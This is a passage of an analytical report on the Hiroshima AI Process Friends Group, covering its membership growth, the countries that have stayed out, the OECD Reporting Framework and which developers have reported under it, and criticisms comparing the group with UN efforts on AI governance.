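Only the G7 members and the OECD took part in the session on AI security. Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea joined for the other agenda item, the protection of young people online. The discussion of frontier AI therefore did not include Kenya, a member of the Friends Group, or Egypt, one of the four governments leading projects under the group's Action Plan.

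A small meeting limits who learns the details of a serious vulnerability, which can help attackers, and eight governments and the OECD can agree on a response faster than 70 members can. Still, the G7's chair described the risks of frontier AI as global by nature. A country outside the G7 may be using the same model when an incident occurs, and the Friends Group has no published procedure for warning its members.

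## Who has joined, who has stayed out, and whose developers report

The Friends Group gained 21 members, all of them countries, between its launch in May 2024 and August 2026. Six joined in the first seven months, three in the next eleven, and twelve after that. Japan was inviting governments to the second Tokyo meeting for part of this last period, which may have helped.

| Date | Members | Who joined |
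|---|---|---|
| 2 May 2024 | 49 | 48 founding countries and the EU |
| December 2024 | 55 | Kenya, Brunei, Nigeria, Israel, Cambodia, Viet Nam |
| October 2025 | 58 | Malaysia, Indonesia, Egypt |
| November 2025 | 59 | Switzerland |
| February 2026 | 62 | Philippines, Senegal, Peru |
| March 2026 | 66 | Four more countries |
| August 2026 | 70 | Four more countries |

The totals up to March 2026 come from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, and 春夏冬 took the August figure from the ministry's list. Neither the ministry's March announcement nor 春夏冬's article names the eight newest members.

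Cambodia's telecommunications ministry says the country joined in May 2024, while the Japanese ministry lists its entry under 6 September. The later date fits better with Iida's count of 53 members on 30 June, which equals the founders plus Kenya, Brunei, Nigeria and Israel, without Cambodia. Cambodia may have decided to join in May and formally told Japan in September.

### From the OECD to Southeast Asia

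In October 2025 the ministry published a full list of 57 countries and the EU. Nine of the countries had joined since the launch, and the other 48 were founders. Of these 48, 36 belonged to the OECD and 31 were European, including all 27 EU members. Only seven founders belonged to neither the OECD nor the EU: Argentina, India, Laos, Serbia, Singapore, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). None of the founders was African.

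*Shaping Global AI Governance*, a May 2024 report by Habuka and Socol de la Osa for the American think tank CSIS, which CFISS reposted, describes the group's founders as primarily OECD members.

A regional count up to February 2026 shows that the membership has since become more varied. The count lists Cyprus under Europe, Mexico under Latin America and Türkiye under the Middle East.

| Region | Founding countries | Countries in February 2026 |
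|---|---|---|
| Europe | 31 | 32 |
| Asia, without the Middle East | 6 | 12 |
| Latin America | 5 | 6 |
| Middle East | 2 | 3 |
| Canada and the United States | 2 | 2 |
| Australia and New Zealand | 2 | 2 |
| Africa | 0 | 4 |
| **Total** | **48** | **61** |

All six new Asian members are in Southeast Asia. Three ASEAN countries were founders, and by February 2026 nine of the bloc's 11 members had joined, all except Myanmar and Timor-Leste. Japan has focused much of its AI diplomacy on this region, where it has had the most success.

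The group has few members elsewhere in the Global South. Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria and Senegal were the only African members in February 2026, and India was the only one in South Asia. No Pacific island state had joined.

All 38 OECD members had joined by November 2025, with Israel and Switzerland the last to do so. The eight countries that joined after February 2026 must therefore be from outside the OECD. With them, OECD members make up 55% of the group's countries, down from 75% at the launch.

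### The countries that have not joined

By February 2026 the group included 14 of the 19 countries in the G20, a forum of large economies. The other five were Brazil, China, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. Pakistan, Bangladesh, Ethiopia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, each with more than 100 million people, had not joined either. Brazil sent an observer to Tokyo in March but had still not joined.

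None of the five G20 governments seems to have publicly explained its absence, and it is unclear whether Japan invited them all. Four belong to BRICS, a bloc of large emerging economies that often presents itself as a counterweight to the G7. BRICS membership can't fully explain their absence, since Egypt, India, Indonesia and the UAE are also members and have joined the Friends Group.

Saudi Arabia's absence is a little surprising because its neighbour, the UAE, treated membership as good publicity. Arab News reported that the UAE was at first the only Arab country in the group, and quoted its AI minister, Omar Sultan AlOlama, who wrote that the country "shines as a symbol of innovation and collaboration". Egypt became the second Arab member in 2025. South Africa's government has not joined, but a South African company, Impact AI, belongs to the Partners' Community.

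China has its own project, the World AI Cooperation Organisation, an intergovernmental body that it says will promote cooperation and global governance. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement to establish it on 16 July 2026, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). They included Brazil, Russia and ten African countries, more than twice the number of African countries in the Friends Group in February. Serbia, a founding member of the Friends Group, also signed, so a government doesn't have to choose between them. Unlike the new organisation, the Friends Group doesn't appear to have a signed agreement behind it.

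### How the Reporting Framework works

Only companies and other organisations can report, not governments. The OECD's questionnaire mixes multiple-choice questions with space for longer answers. The original version, which the ministry summarises, has seven topics:

- identifying and evaluating risks
- managing risks and information security
- transparency reporting on advanced AI systems
- the organisation's governance, handling of incidents and transparency
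- verifying content and showing where it came from
- research and investment to make AI safer and reduce risks to society
- advancing human and global interests

Under the first topic, for example, the OECD asks how an organisation defines or classifies AI risks. Under the fifth, it asks whether users can recognise AI-generated content through labels, watermarks or similar methods. Such questions call for a description and set no minimum standard, so a company with weak safeguards could give complete and honest answers.

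The OECD publishes every report in full. Organisations must answer all the questions, renew the report at least once a year and attest that it is accurate to the best of their knowledge. OECD staff check that the organisation is in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, they don't check whether the answers are true. The OECD's website shows the names and logos of organisations that report, but the OECD states that this is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the Code.

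The OECD can remove an organisation from the website for letting its report go out of date, ignoring a request for more information, knowingly giving inaccurate information, or acting in a way that doesn't match its report. The last of these grounds gives the reports some force, but the OECD doesn't verify the answers, so a journalist, researcher or former employee would probably have to discover the mismatch.

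The ministry says an organisation can report if it is in an OECD country, a GPAI country or a country that has committed to the OECD's AI Principles. Joining the Friends Group doesn't make a country's developers eligible. Developers in all 38 OECD members qualify, and so evidently do those in India and Romania, because organisations there have reported. Kenya and Laos are outside the OECD, so their developers could report only if their governments had also joined GPAI or endorsed the principles.

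The rule also allows developers in some countries outside the Friends Group to report. Brazil endorsed the OECD's principles in 2019, so a Brazilian company can report whether or not its government joins. China meets none of the three conditions, so developers based there, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, cannot report.

Adding members to the Friends Group won't necessarily lead to more reports from developers, because the countries Japan is keenest to recruit are the least likely to have an organisation that could report.

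### Whose developers have reported

The OECD tested the first questionnaire in the summer of 2024 with 20 organisations from 10 countries, according to CAIDP. It published the first 19 reports in April 2025, and by November there were 24. The ministry's slides for that month list nine organisations from Japan, seven from the United States, two each from Canada and Germany, and one each from Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea. A heading in the slides gives the American total as six, but seven names follow it.

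Organisations in G7 countries produced 20 of the 24 reports, but none came from Britain, France or Italy, although all three governments had helped to write the Code. The Friends Group had 59 members at the time, and organisations in only eight of them had reported. None of those eight was in Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia.

Infosys had submitted a 25th report by February 2026, according to the ministry. It was the first from a country that belongs to neither the OECD nor the EU. The total was still 25 in early May. Even that total overstates the Code's reach among the developers it was written for, because it includes Fayston Preparatory School, and by Iida's count only half of the first 20 organisations were AI developers.

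The OECD launched version 2.0 of the framework in Paris on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. It simplified the questionnaire, mainly to attract small and medium-sized companies, and extended it to cover newer technology such as AI agents. The new version distinguishes between developing models, building applications on them and putting AI systems to use, so each organisation can concentrate on the questions for its own role. This partly addresses companies' complaints about the effort of reporting and opens the framework to many more companies.

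OECD (2026) lists more than 50 organisations that had already promised to report under the new version. Many are French, including Capgemini, Mistral AI and RATP, which runs much of the public transport in Paris. France's G7 presidency probably helped to recruit them. Mistral AI and the Canadian company Cohere develop advanced models themselves, so their reports would fill gaps. Anthropic and NTT, which reported in the first round, are not on the list, but organisations can report without having promised to.

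By 2 October 2026, the OECD had published 31 reports under version 2.0. Even if all 31 came from organisations that had pledged to report, at least 20 others that had pledged had not yet reported. They had also missed the 1 September cut-off for the OECD's next analysis of the reports, given in its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The OECD accepts reports at any time, so they haven't broken their pledges.

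The number of reports rose from 25 in the whole first round to 31, while the number from Japanese companies fell from nine to seven. 春夏冬 compares the 31 with only the 19 reports of April 2025, seven of which were Japanese, and concludes that all the growth came from abroad. The comparison with the whole first round is fairer. Part of the rise may come from the wider rules, since companies that only use AI can now report alongside those that develop it.

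### Criticisms of the group

CAIDP, which wants enforceable law, objects most directly to voluntary rules. In June 2025 it called the Hiroshima AI Process "critical progress" and welcomed the first reports, but asked the G7's leaders to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI and to prohibit systems that violate human rights. CAIDP was writing about the process as a whole, but its criticism applies even more to the Friends Group because member governments, unlike developers, have no code to follow or questionnaire to answer.

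春夏冬 is sceptical for a more practical reason, arguing that wider membership won't by itself lead to more reporting. The figures support this. The group grew from 59 to 70 members between November 2025 and August 2026, but the largest known set of new pledges came from France, a founding member.

Defenders of the voluntary approach can reply that publication itself puts pressure on companies. Once a company publicly describes its safety tests, customers and regulators can ask about them, and a false description could damage its reputation. A government can also use the G7's work in its own guidance, as Japan did in its AI guidelines for business. In December 2025 Japan adopted further guidelines under its new AI law. The ministry notes that the government drew these up in line with the aims of international norms, and that companies offering AI products should use such norms. But both sets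 of guidelines are voluntary, and they come from the country that started the process.

Similar examples from other members are scarce. The closest is the planned mapping of the Code against ASEAN's guide, which wouldn't change either document. The argument about public pressure is reasonable, but it mostly supports the Reporting Framework, because companies in G7 countries could have reported just as easily without the Friends Group.

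Seven rich democracies and the EU agreed on the Guiding Principles and the Code, and the Friends Group's other members could only endorse the result. Those members now include India, Indonesia and Nigeria, which together have about two billion people. The G7 calls the texts living documents that it can update, but it has announced no role for the Friends Group in revising them.

Few governments would object to developers testing their systems, fixing faults and labelling AI-generated content, and members support only the "spirit" of the process, so they can keep their own rules. Egypt, Singapore and Thailand also lead projects in the Action Plan, which gives them a say in the group's activities but not in the rules it promotes.

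Governments that want every country to have a say in AI governance can turn to the United Nations. The UN's members adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024, and the Japanese ministry lists stronger international governance of AI as one of the Compact's five objectives. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, co-chaired by El Salvador and Estonia. Uruguay spoke there for the Group of 77 and China (2026), a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, only about 20 of which had joined the Friends Group by February.

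The UN has a better claim to be universal, with 193 member states compared with the Friends Group's 69 countries. According to Iida's slides for the ministry, the UN has also committed to a high-level review of the Compact in the General Assembly session that begins in September 2027. The Friends Group has announced no comparable review of its own work.

Japan's best reply is that a smaller group of willing governments can move faster and handle practical matters. A text that almost every country must agree on tends to be general, and the UN dialogue doesn't collect reports from companies. The OECD calls its framework the only international one through which organisations report on their efforts to make AI trustworthy. Governments can also take part in both the group and the UN dialogue, as Estonia does. But the reports are public, so an official in Brazil or South Africa can read them as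 easily as one in a member country.
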